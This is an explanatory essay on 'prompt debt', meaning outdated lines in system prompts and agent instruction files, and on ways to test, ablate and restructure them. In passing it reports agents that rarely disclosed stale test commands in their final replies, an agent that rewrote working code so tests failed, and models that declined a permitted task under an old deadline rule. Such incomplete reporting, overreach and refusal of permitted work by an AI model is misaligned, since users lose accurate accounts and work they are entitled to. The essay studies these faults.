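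The goblin rule's long history is public because OpenAI chose to write it up. The failures in Claude Code and Grok are also known in detail only because Anthropic and xAI explained them, both under pressure. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early communications had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that Anthropic's explanation came roughly seven weeks after the earliest fault shipped. In xAI's case, Grok had posted its replies publicly.

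A company also chooses which cause to name. Both Anthropic and xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. Anthropic's account is more credible because it is detailed and includes two faults unrelated to the prompt's wording. Still, a bad prompt line is convenient to blame because a company can delete it the same day and say the problem is fixed.

These incidents can't show how often prompts cause failures, and they probably misrepresent which kind is most common. The failures in Claude Code and Grok each began at a known time, so engineers could compare behaviour before and after. If an old prompt line has been making a shop's assistant slightly worse for two years, engineers have no such date to investigate, and customers have no better version to compare it with.

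## Instructions that outlast the model or fault they were written for

Harrow Lamps' line about its summer sale was correct in July but out of date by December. Correct instructions become outdated in three main ways.

| What changed | Example | Why no error appears |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the model | "Be concise", written for a wordy model, now applies to one that is already brief | The replies are valid, only too short |
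| The product or code changes | An instruction file gives a test command for a folder that has moved | The agent finds another way to run the tests |
| The original fault disappears | A rule says to check the newest log entry first, which the agent now does anyway | The answers are right with or without the rule |

Outdated program settings are easier to notice than outdated prompt instructions. Claude Fable 5 let developers force the model to call a particular tool, but according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the same request to Fable 5.1 returns an error. An engineer has to fix the request before the product works again. The server returns no error when a sentence in a prompt is no longer true or useful. Goedecke writes in *Prompts are technical debt too* that prompts "decay silently", and that a developer may conclude that the new model is disappointing.

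### References to code that has moved

Outdated references are the easiest stale instructions to count, because a program can check whether a named file or function still exists. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran such a program on developers' instruction files from 356 public GitHub repositories. They found 18,048 references that were valid when a developer first committed the file, of which 230 (1.3%) had since gone stale. The stale references were in 82 repositories (23.0%), and the median affected repository had one. For example, the AGENTS.md file of the mistral.rs project named a conversion script that no longer existed.

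The 23.0% is a rough figure. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references, 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and six were unclear. If errors were spread evenly, at least about 15% of the repositories would still have a stale reference. But the checker ignored references that developers added in later edits, so the true share could be above 23%.

A stale reference matters only if the agent uses it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three real stale lines from open-source projects and had Claude Code fix 22 small planted bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed. They did 732 runs across two models. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

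| Stale line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a code file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

No task required the file in the last row, so the agents had no reason to look for it. Every task required running tests, but the stale test command's failure was well hidden. The testing program found no tests in the old folder and exited with an error. The agents had sent its output through a second command that shortens long text, and the shell reported only that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs with the stale command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own repair ran no tests.

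The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the instruction they had, so a study that measured only success would have found no problem. Sonnet made about two more tool calls with the stale test command than with the corrected one (7.8 compared with 5.8), though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Deleting the command didn't help, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests and again needed 7.8 calls. Agents mentioned the problem in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs that used a stale path. No agent corrected an instruction file, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

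### When the file and the code disagree

An agent that follows a wrong file path soon finds nothing there, but it can follow a wrong convention without causing an error. Suppose a team switches from print statements to a logging tool and leaves "Use print() for progress messages" in its instruction file. New code with print statements will run but won't match the rest of the project.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested such conflicts by building 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, they included projects with the two sides swapped, so a model's own preference couldn't decide the result. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project.

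In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file had an extra sentence that instructed the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency.

| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
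| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

When the sentence was absent, 90.1% of the two agents' combined choices followed the file, and when it was present, 91.4% followed the code. Without it, Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict and usually followed the file anyway. Codex sometimes rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. With the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code and every run passed its tests.

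Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, because the harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as lower-ranked tool output. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out others, because the experiment never changed how the code reached the model.

The fix also assumes that the file is the outdated source, as it was by design in all 40 projects. Some teams write down a new convention first and update the code gradually. In such a project, the sentence would make agents copy the old style when they should follow the file. The sentence is therefore most useful where nobody maintains the instruction file. Its request for a list of inconsistencies may be more useful in the long run, because a maintainer can use the list to correct the file or the code, whichever is wrong.

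### Replaying old failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's case study examines whether rules are still needed after the failures that led to them. It covers six weeks in September and October 2026 in one personal repository of text files and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. Three AI agent tools edited the repository daily. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could recur, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a written rule or an automatic check and logged the reason.

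The repository had no automatic way to retire rules. Its rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Pruning by hand cut them to 11,877 words, but three weeks later they were back up to 15,122.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures. Of these, 23 led to a written rule, 38 to a fix in code, and 57 only to a correction of the affected document. Stale documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, although 35 of those came from two audits on a single day.

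To test whether old fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without fix | Failures with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
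| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a git command | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

In three of the four tasks Sonnet completed, the old failure didn't occur even without the fix. This is limited evidence that the fixes are obsolete. Both copies in the em-dash test contained a written ban on em-dashes, so that test covered only the automatic check. In the git test, the model never tried the dangerous command, so the block was never triggered.

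So the study actually tested the removal of only one written rule, the one about reversed decisions. It did so in three runs, and a failure that still happened half the time would have a one in eight chance of not appearing in any of them. The original incidents also involved different models and tools, so an improvement in the model isn't the only possible explanation for the failure's absence. One person wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and settled the disputed labels.

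The outdated counts did return, probably because repository changes cause them rather than a model's habits. Adding a skill makes an old count wrong, however good the model is. A model can find some of these errors when asked. In a separate test with 47 known stale statements, Sonnet 5.5 found about half in an average audit and 30 in three audits combined. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12 statements.

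Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. The 30 replay sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

### Why a prompt depends on the model version

A patch corrects the difference between what a company wants and what a model does by default, so the right amount of correction depends on the default. Suppose Harrow Lamps wants replies of about 100 words, and its old model writes 200. Adding "Be brief" to the system prompt works if it halves the length. But if the next model writes 110 words by default and the instruction still halves the length, customers get 55-word replies, about half as long as Harrow wants.

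The vendors' current guides contain many real examples. Those below come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

| Old instruction | New model | Vendor's advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reconsider it, because the model is already more concise |
| Verify your answer before finishing | Claude Opus 5 | Remove it, because it causes excessive checking |
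| A long block against lists and bold text | Claude Fable 5.1 | Remove or shorten it, because it can suppress useful structure |
| "If in doubt, use [tool]" | Claude Opus 4.6 | Remove it, because the model will use the tool too often |
| Answer directly without deliberating | Claude Fable 5.2 | Lower the effort setting, because the instruction often fails |

Advice for one model can be wrong for another from the same company. Anthropic recommends the verification line in general but names Opus 5 as the exception. A company that switches between Claude models may therefore need more than one prompt. Claude Code already varies its prompt by model. According to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, the Opus 4.8 prompt fell from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words.

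OpenAI advised cutting more from old prompts for GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that these prompts often describe a process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* summarises the recommended method as starting with the smallest prompt that does the job, then adjusting it using representative examples. OpenAI also revised its own Model Spec in August 2026, removing outdated guidance for models without reasoning.

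A new model can also follow an instruction that its predecessor ignored. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to AGENTS.md files and skills than earlier models, and that conflicting guidance in them may make it stop work early. The guide strongly recommends auditing these files.

The vendors' guides give no figures for the effect of keeping an old instruction. The nearest measurement came by accident from Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, which used old copies of a repository. The repository had a rule that agents should stop and ask before non-essential work when a deadline was near. The agents read the current date from the computer, which made the deadlines in the old copies look imminent.

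Given the same rule and the same time-estimation task, Sonnet 4.5 did the work in all six runs, while Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 declined it in all six. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash declined it in three of six. The newer Claude models were arguably following the rule better, but a user who upgraded would have found that the task no longer worked. This is one rule in one repository, so it shows that an upgrade can have a large effect but doesn't show how often that happens.

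The position of an instruction can also depend on the model. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's server places text from a request's top-level "instructions" field after the conversation instead of before it. A developer who changes only the model name may therefore move an application's rules to the other end of the prompt. Laddha and colleagues found that position can affect which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, so the move could also change the application's behaviour.

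### Breunig's case against hand-tuned prompts

The writer Drew Breunig (2026) argues in *The Problem is Prompt Debt* that hand-tuning prompts ties products to ageing models: "You can't be model agnostic if you're hand-tuning prompts". He describes a team that adds a line for each reported error and repeats it more sternly if the error persists. Eventually new fixes undo old ones, and colleagues can no longer understand the prompt. By then, the team has fitted every fix to one model's behaviour, so a different model fails in new ways.

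Breunig cites a report by the monitoring company Datadog, which found that GPT-4o was still the most-used model in its customers' traffic in March 2026, after OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT. This shows that many companies stay with old models, but it doesn't explain why, and some may not need a better one. Breunig also cites more direct evidence, a Berkeley-led study which found that companies keep older models because newer ones break their existing agents.

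Breunig proposes defining the product's behaviour with tests and having software such as DSPy or GEPA search for a prompt that passes them. Breunig claims, without giving measurements, that evaluating a new model would then take hours rather than weeks. A generated prompt is fitted to the model that the software tested it on, so it may not transfer to another model any better than a handwritten one. A team can reuse the tests, however, and could also use good tests to revise its prompt by hand.

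Some handwritten rules carry over from one model to another. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, Gemini followed unmodified rules, written mainly during work with Claude, in the two tasks replayed on it. Two tasks are too few to establish that such rules generally carry over.

### Rules that state lasting policy

Many rules were never corrections to a model, which is the strongest objection to the advice about deletion. Harrow's $200 refund limit reflects what its finance team will accept. Neither a new model nor evidence that the model rarely offers large refunds gives Harrow a reason to raise it. Product Compass makes a similar distinction, advising developers to keep their constraints, put dates on adjustments made for a particular model, and delete instructions that only helped weaker models through a task.

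This reply is right about policies, but a policy's wording can still become outdated. Anthropic publishes a block of instructions for applications that might receive questions about children's medicine. The policy is to take a dose from the product's label and never from the model's memory. The block comes in several versions, and Anthropic tells developers to copy the one for their model exactly. One version has a clause about users in emotional distress that the others lack. A company that changes models should therefore keep the policy and test the wording again.

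It can also be difficult to tell which lines are policies and which are corrections, especially when nobody has recorded the reasons for them. "Do not apologise" could be a lawyer's rule about admitting fault, which should stay in the prompt through every upgrade. In Harrow's case it was a response to one model's excessive apologies, a fault the next model may not have.

The two kinds of rule also need different evidence before anyone deletes them. Harrow can remove "Do not apologise" after a few good test conversations, because it can put the line back if the grovelling returns. Removing "Do not reveal one person's account details to another" requires more evidence than that, because a single failure could expose a customer's address.

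## Testing what each line of a prompt does

If Harrow Lamps deleted its rule about account details and the assistant then revealed someone's details in one conversation out of 100, a test of 50 conversations would have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of showing no failures. Harrow would need about 300 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it was below one in 1,000. Those tests would cover only the behaviour that the rule was meant to control, so a team also has to test for side effects.

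### A procedure for changing a prompt

Suppose Harrow's assistant told 6 of last week's 40 refund customers that their money would arrive the same day, when card refunds take up to five working days. A careful fix has six steps:

1. State the fault in a form that a test can check: the assistant promises a refund sooner than Harrow can deliver it.
2. Turn the real conversations into a test and confirm that the current prompt sometimes fails it.
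3. Add the line ("Card refunds take up to five working days") and run the test again.
4. Run all the older tests on every model the product supports.
5. Release the new prompt to a small share of customers first, and keep the old version ready.
6. Record why the line exists and when someone should review it.

The second step needs repeated runs. At the observed failure rate of 15%, a single run would pass 85% of the time, and the tester might conclude that nothing was wrong. Twenty runs would all pass only about 4% of the time.

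Before adding the line, the team should also check whether the existing instructions caused the fault, as *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) recommends. For example, the description of Harrow's refund tool might contain the word "instant", and correcting it would fix the fault without adding a line to maintain.

The fourth step covers every model because results on one may not hold for the next. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 3 preserved all the small tests embedded in Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 preserved none, and Haiku 4.5 preserved all of them. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises teams that plan to change both the model and the prompt to test the new model with the old prompt first, so that they can tell which change caused a fault. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes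 a fixed set of tests, including past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change.

Dingler recommends gradual release and a way to restore the old prompt, and Anthropic promised gradual releases for riskier changes after its trouble with Claude Code. This advice is sensible, but these sources don't measure whether teams that follow it have fewer failures. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, still lists as open the basic question of what counts as a regression when the same prompt gives different answers on different runs.

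### What it costs to test every line

The procedure tests a new line. A team can check whether an old line still has any effect by running an ablation, which means repeating the tests without that line.

*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as p_new < p_base − δ. The two p's are success rates after and before the change, and δ is the fall that the team is willing to tolerate. Because success rates vary by chance, the number of runs depends on how small a fall the team wants to detect. A standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of independent runs for each version:

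n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the success rate with the line and p₂ the rate without it. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power to detect a real fall of that size. For a fall from 70% to 67%:

n = 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,760

Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks. Testing the full prompt and 56 versions that each omit one block would take about 214,000 runs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays cost about 12 cents each. At that price, the tests would cost about $25,000.

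| Fall to detect | Runs per version | Runs for 57 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 | 20,000 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 | 78,000 |
| 70% to 67% | 3,760 | 214,000 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,300 | 1.9 million |

Small studies can therefore rule out only large effects. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an experiment by Khatri that compared coding agents with and without instruction files. It found no measurable improvement in 288 runs, but could rule out only effects larger than roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Jarmak also cites a study of 60,000 agent runs in which scores from single passes through a benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a three-point difference between two such passes could easily be chance.

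Testing many lines also produces false alarms. If none of the 56 blocks had any effect, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about three of them. Lowering the rate for each block to 5% ÷ 56 would solve this but would more than double the number of runs. Retesting the flagged blocks with fresh runs usually adds fewer runs.

### Pairing tests and removing lines in groups

Running both versions on the same tasks can mean far fewer runs are needed. Tasks easy enough for both versions to pass, or hard enough for both to fail, don't show which version is better. McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for pass-or-fail results, uses only the tasks where the results differ.

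Suppose the two versions differ on 10% of tasks, with 6.5% passing only when the line is present and 3.5% only when it is absent. The overall difference is still three points, but the approximate number of tasks is much smaller:

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 870

The saving depends on results differing on only 10% of tasks. If the model is so inconsistent that they differ on about 43%, as two unrelated sets of runs would here, pairing saves nothing. A team can estimate that rate by running the unchanged prompt twice. Both versions must also start from the same conditions, so Harrow would have to reset its test orders after each refund.

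A team can also save runs by removing several blocks at once. It could divide the 56 blocks into eight groups of seven, remove one group at a time, and then test blocks individually only in groups whose removal changed the results. The last two rows below assume that this happened for one group.

| Design | Runs |
|---|---|
| Single blocks, independent runs | 214,000 |
| Single blocks, same tasks | 50,000 |
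| Groups, then seven single blocks, independent runs | 60,000 |
| Groups, then seven single blocks, same tasks | 14,000 |

At 12 cents a run, the last design costs about $1,650. It can miss a helpful line and a harmful one in the same group, because their effects can cancel out. But it can expose duplicate rules, which look useless when tested one at a time, because removing a group that contains both copies shows their combined effect. If the copies are in different groups, each group may still look useless.

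An ablation result also applies only to the prompt the line was removed from. Removing a long block takes out its guidance and shortens the prompt, and Jarmak suggests testing an intermediate version, where possible, to separate such effects.

Testing combinations of instructions soon becomes impractical. *EDGEGEN* (2026) generates test requests from combinations of an agent's policy rules, but uses only the five most important rules because five already give 32 combinations. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) calculates that a public library of more than 10,000 agent skills has over 50 million pairs, and recommends testing a sample. None of the systems it surveyed ran any of the kinds of regression test it proposes.

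*AgentAssay* tries to reduce the cost in other ways. A conventional check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each takes 5,000 runs. *AgentAssay* adjusts the number of runs to how much the agent's behaviour varies, compares more than pass or fail, and reuses recorded runs. It reports that this cuts the cost by a factor of 5 to 20 with the same error rates. Recorded runs are less useful for testing a prompt change, though, because a run made with the old prompt can't show how the model responds to a new line.

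### Getting tests from a prompt's history

Each patch is evidence of a fault that someone noticed, so a prompt's edit history can serve as a partial list of tests. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to write automatic checks. In the paper's example, a developer working on film recommendations adds an instruction not to mention the user's race or other sensitive attributes, and SPADE turns that edit into a check on every recommendation.

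The system used GPT-4 to classify each edit and then write a Python check, which could itself query a model. It examined the whole edit history because developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money while still expecting the same behaviour. The researchers developed their categories from 19 prompt pipelines used by customers of LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications.

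The tests of SPADE covered nine pipelines, with about 75 labelled outputs for each. The main difficulty was having too many checks. For an outfit-suggestion product, a simple filter kept 67 checks that each wrongly rejected no more than a quarter of the good outputs, but together rejected 88% of the good outputs. SPADE chose 40 checks that together rejected 22% of the good outputs, but they caught only 62% of the bad ones, compared with 97% for the larger set.

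| Nine pipelines | Simple filter | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Total checks | 235 | 168 |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected, average | 32% | 10% |
| Bad outputs caught, average | 99.7% | 93% |

The abstract describes these gains as 14% fewer checks and 21% fewer false failures, but these are percentage-point differences, and the relative reductions are larger. Shankar and colleagues measured the results on the same labelled outputs that SPADE used to choose the checks, so SPADE might do worse on new outputs. Some checks in an early public version were also poor. For example, when given an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched the reply for the word "unrelated".

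*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection built by several of the same researchers, with 2,087 prompts and 12,623 criteria for checking their outputs. Small open models trained on the collection scored 20.93% higher on average than GPT-4o at proposing criteria, at lower cost. But the score measures how closely a model's list resembles reference criteria that GPT-4o had drafted and then revised in two further passes. It doesn't measure how many bad outputs the checks would catch.

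Maintainers can generate tests from a prompt even if it has no saved history. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts rules from the current text and writes test inputs for each. It also reverses each rule and writes inputs likely to lead a model to break the original. The tool links each test to its rule, so a maintainer who deletes a rule can find its tests.

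Across 22 prompts and four models, these tests produced more rule-breaking outputs on average than tests from a model given only the prompt and a request for good tests. The reversed rules worked best. About 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt, and the model added the rest to fill gaps. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each test once, used a model to judge the results, and covered only single exchanges.

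More recent work tests whole conversations. *AgenTest* (2026) derived tests from business rules and ran them in three areas of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. It found violations of 89 distinct rules with one model and 121 with another, including skipped authorisation and confirmation steps. Measuring only whether the agent completed its task would not have revealed them.

*AdaT²* (2026) focuses on boundaries, where a small change in the request should change the response. Harrow could test its refund limit with requests for $199, $200 and $201. *AdaT²* also criticises an earlier test generator, AgentEval, because many of its tests expected behaviour that the agent's prompt, tools and documents didn't support. When a generated test fails, the test itself may therefore be wrong.

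### How a passing test suite can miss harm

The most obvious gap is behaviour that nobody tests. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited, in two studies, agents that guided people through reflection exercises. In the second study, the agent was instructed not to be overly agreeable, yet it validated the participant in 51.7% of its turns. It followed only rules that could be graded, and none of the rules about how to behave. A test suite covering only the easily graded rules would have made the agent look much more obedient than it was.

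The audit also contained a rough ablation in a deployed product. One study's prompt included an instruction that the other's lacked, and the researchers saw no difference in behaviour. The studies also had different participants, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test of removing the instruction.

A team can look for gaps in its test suite by deliberately adding faults to the prompt. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a model writes plausible faults into a prompt, and a separate probe checks whether each one changes behaviour. 87% of them did. If a fault changes behaviour and every test still passes, the suite has a gap. Harrow could change the returns period in its prompt from 30 days to 90 and see whether any test fails.

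Overall scores can also hide damage. If a new line fixes eight of Harrow's 100 tests and breaks eight others, the total stays the same. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about models that predict physical events and not about prompts, compares each test's results before and after a change. It treats a worse result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

With inconsistent models, even that can produce too many alarms. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups related tests that tend to pass or fail together. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group and uses the agent's logs to predict which groups have got worse. On software-repair tasks, it ranked the affected groups higher than a random order did, which helps a team that can't run every test.

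Many checks also depend on a model acting as judge, since a simple program can't tell whether a reply is polite. Jarmak gives an example in which a judge and a person agree on 90 of 100 replies, passing 85 and failing five. Of the other ten, the judge passes five that the person fails, and the person passes five that the judge fails. The judge therefore passes half of the ten replies that the person fails. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only 0.44.

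Errors like these make a regression much harder to detect. If that judge scored the fall from 70% to 67%, the measured fall would be only about 1.3 points, and detecting it would take about 13,900 runs per version instead of 3,760. Checking the judge also requires many known failures. When 2% of replies are bad, a random sample of 100 contains about two, so if the judge misses one, its estimated detection rate changes by 50 points.

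### A record for each rule

Jarmak recommends that every instruction in a standing context file have an owner, a reason, a failure it is meant to prevent, a review trigger and a deletion condition. Harrow's record for one of its patches might look like this:

| Field | Entry for "Do not apologise" |
|---|---|
| Owner | Support lead |
| Reason | Customers complained about grovelling replies in April 2026 |
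| Target failure | More than one apology in a reply |
| Review trigger | A new model, or a change to another line about tone |
| Deletion condition | Without the line, no more than 2% of 500 test replies contain a second apology |

The deletion condition is especially useful because the person who adds a line knows what would make it unnecessary. Without that condition, a later maintainer has to invent a standard for deleting the line.

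*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a coding project in which rule R17 requires developers to add certain new network clients to a security allowlist. The rule's record gives its scope, reason, date (February 28, 2026) and the code-review comment that led to it. The record has no deletion condition, so a maintainer would know where the rule came from but not when to remove it.

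*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* suggests reviewing an instruction file when the agent makes errors, when the project changes, and periodically to check that the file is still accurate. Its data don't establish how often the periodic checks should happen, and it recommends basing the interval on how active the project is.

Nobody has tested the complete record of reasons, owners, review triggers and deletion conditions. The nearest evidence is Chakrabarti's laboratory experiment, in which recorded reasons kept prompts short, but it didn't test the other parts. McMillan found that no controlled comparison had validated the common advice on instruction-file length and placement.

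Records can go out of date too. One of Jarmak's files contained 35 rules while its header still listed 29. A program can check that the count is right, that every rule has an owner, and that no review date has passed, but a person has to judge whether the reason for each rule is still true.

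## Restructuring prompts and moving rules into code or training

Owners and review dates make a prompt easier to maintain, but the model still receives every rule on every call and may not follow it. Harrow Lamps could instead split its prompt into modules, load some instructions only when a conversation needs them, or enforce some rules in software. The model's developer can also train a behaviour into the model, so that the prompt doesn't need a rule for it. Each of these changes removes some prompt debt but adds something else to maintain.

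### Compiling a prompt from modules

*Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation* (Mahesh, 2026), by an engineer at Google, describes how to build a prompt much as programmers build software. Teams write each topic in its own file. A main template lists the files to include and leaves blanks for values that vary. A program called a transpiler fills in the template and produces the finished prompt.

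Mahesh's example is an agent that investigates outages. If a setting called `allow_remediation` is true, the finished prompt lets the agent recommend repairs but requires human approval for destructive ones. Otherwise, it tells the agent not to recommend repairs.

The build fails if a file is missing, a blank has no value, or files include each other in a circle. Another check rebuilds the prompt and compares it with the saved copy, so reviewers can read the exact text that an edit produces. This check ensures only that the saved prompt matches its source files. Mahesh writes that it ensures the repository matches what is running in production, but a server could still be running an older version.

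The build can't check meaning, so a prompt containing both "Do not apologise" and "always acknowledge the customer's frustration first" would compile without a warning. Shared modules stop copies of an instruction from diverging, but a mistake in one reaches every agent that includes it. Mahesh reports no measurements, so the case for the method rests mainly on its success with ordinary code.

### Conditions and untested combinations

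OpenDev, the coding agent that assembles its prompt from separate files, uses a predicate, or true-or-false test, to decide whether to load a conditional section. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, the section on git, a tool for tracking changes to code, loads only if `in_git_repo` is true. OpenDev checks the predicates before it opens any section files, so a skipped section uses no tokens.

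Harrow could use the same method. This is how it might work for the customer with the cracked lamp, who has an ordinary account and is writing in December:

| Section | Predicate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and tone | None (always loads) | Loads |
| Refund rules | `has_order` | Loads |
| Summer sale | `today <= sale_end` | Skipped |
| Wholesale terms | `account == "trade"` | Skipped |

The sale line now disappears on time without anyone remembering to remove it. But three conditions allow up to eight versions of the prompt, and ten independent conditions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024. OpenDev also includes one of three sections for particular model providers, or none, which would raise the total to 4,096. Harrow might test the common versions but never the one for a trade customer who has no order and writes during a sale.

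For ten yes-or-no conditions, a team can test six well-chosen versions instead of every possible one and still cover every on-and-off combination of any two conditions. That would expose many clashes between pairs of modules, like those Mason found in Gemini CLI, but it could miss a conflict that appears only when three modules are combined.

Mahesh's transpiler and OpenDev treat missing files differently. OpenDev skips a missing section and starts anyway, which keeps the agent available but could leave out a safety rule without anyone noticing. If the whole folder is missing, OpenDev uses a single fallback prompt, which is another copy for its developers to keep up to date. In Mahesh's transpiler, a missing file would make the build fail, and the team would have to fix the problem before releasing the prompt.

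### Instructions that load on demand

A predicate works when software can tell from simple facts whether a section is relevant. For less predictable needs, many harnesses give the model a list of skills with short descriptions and let it request the full text. OpenDev similarly loads the definitions of tools from outside servers on demand. This takes under 5% of the model's context, compared with 40% when all of them were loaded at the start.

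Loading instructions on demand creates a new fault, because the model may not load one it needs. *Cortex* (2026), a study of ways to test and prune agents' skills and rules, cites an experiment in which an agent used optional workflows in fewer than a fifth of tasks, though some of those workflows may have been unnecessary. If Harrow moved its refund rules into a skill, and the model opened it in 90% of refund conversations and followed it in 98% of those, the model would load and follow the rules in only about 88% of refund conversations. For this reason, Mahesh keeps identity and safety rules in the base prompt and loads only task-specific material on demand.

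Skills are also less common than ordinary instruction files. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a survey of GitHub repositories, fewer than 20% of which used skills or subagents.

The harness can instead insert reminders when they are needed. OpenDev's developers found that in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, the agent gradually stopped following instructions such as "always run the tests". They added eight detectors for situations such as a failed tool call with no retry or an attempt to finish with tasks outstanding. When a detector fires, the harness adds a short reminder just before the model's next step.

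The OpenDev paper reports that reminders worked better as user messages than as system messages, but gives no figures. Some early reminders fired at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them, so OpenDev now limits how often each can appear. Reminders also repeat instructions from the system prompt, so an editor who changes a rule has to find both copies.

### A refund limit as a sentence and as code

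Harrow's prompt contains the line "Never refund more than $200." A programmer could put the limit in the refund tool instead:

```python
REFUND_LIMIT = 200

def issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or order.refunded + amount > REFUND_LIMIT:
        return "Refused: send this request to a member of staff."
    return payments.refund(order, amount)
```

To write the check in code, Harrow has to decide whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole order, which the sentence left unclear. A model could arguably follow the sentence and still pay $240 for the cracked lamp as two refunds of $120. The function adds the order's earlier refunds to the new one and applies the limit to the total.

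The prompt should still mention the limit, or the model may offer a refund that the tool blocks. Harrow can insert the limit from `REFUND_LIMIT` when it builds the prompt, so the prompt and the tool always use the same figure.

The check controls payments but not what the assistant promises. Dingler cites Air Canada, whose support chatbot invented a refund policy that a tribunal made the company honour. A limit in the payment software would not have prevented that. The check also can't make exceptions, so Harrow needs a staff member who can approve reasonable ones.

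*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding harnesses and compared eight of them with versions from three months earlier. It found that rules about behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration. This shows what engineers are choosing, but the study didn't measure whether the change improves performance.

### Permissions, validators and filters

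OpenDev's developers prefer to remove a dangerous tool rather than refuse calls to it. They argue that a model which can see a tool may keep looking for a way to use it. In planning mode, OpenDev therefore gives the model only read-only tools. The argument is sensible, but the paper doesn't compare this approach with ordinary permission checks. Removing one tool also doesn't help if another, such as the Cincinnati agent's command line, can do the same job. Cuadros and Maiga favour enforcement in software because other text can outweigh any written prohibition.

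Permissions can also become configuration debt. OpenDev saves a user's "always allow" choices because people who are asked the same question every session tend to start approving everything. But a saved approval can stay in effect after it is no longer needed, as easily as a prompt line can.

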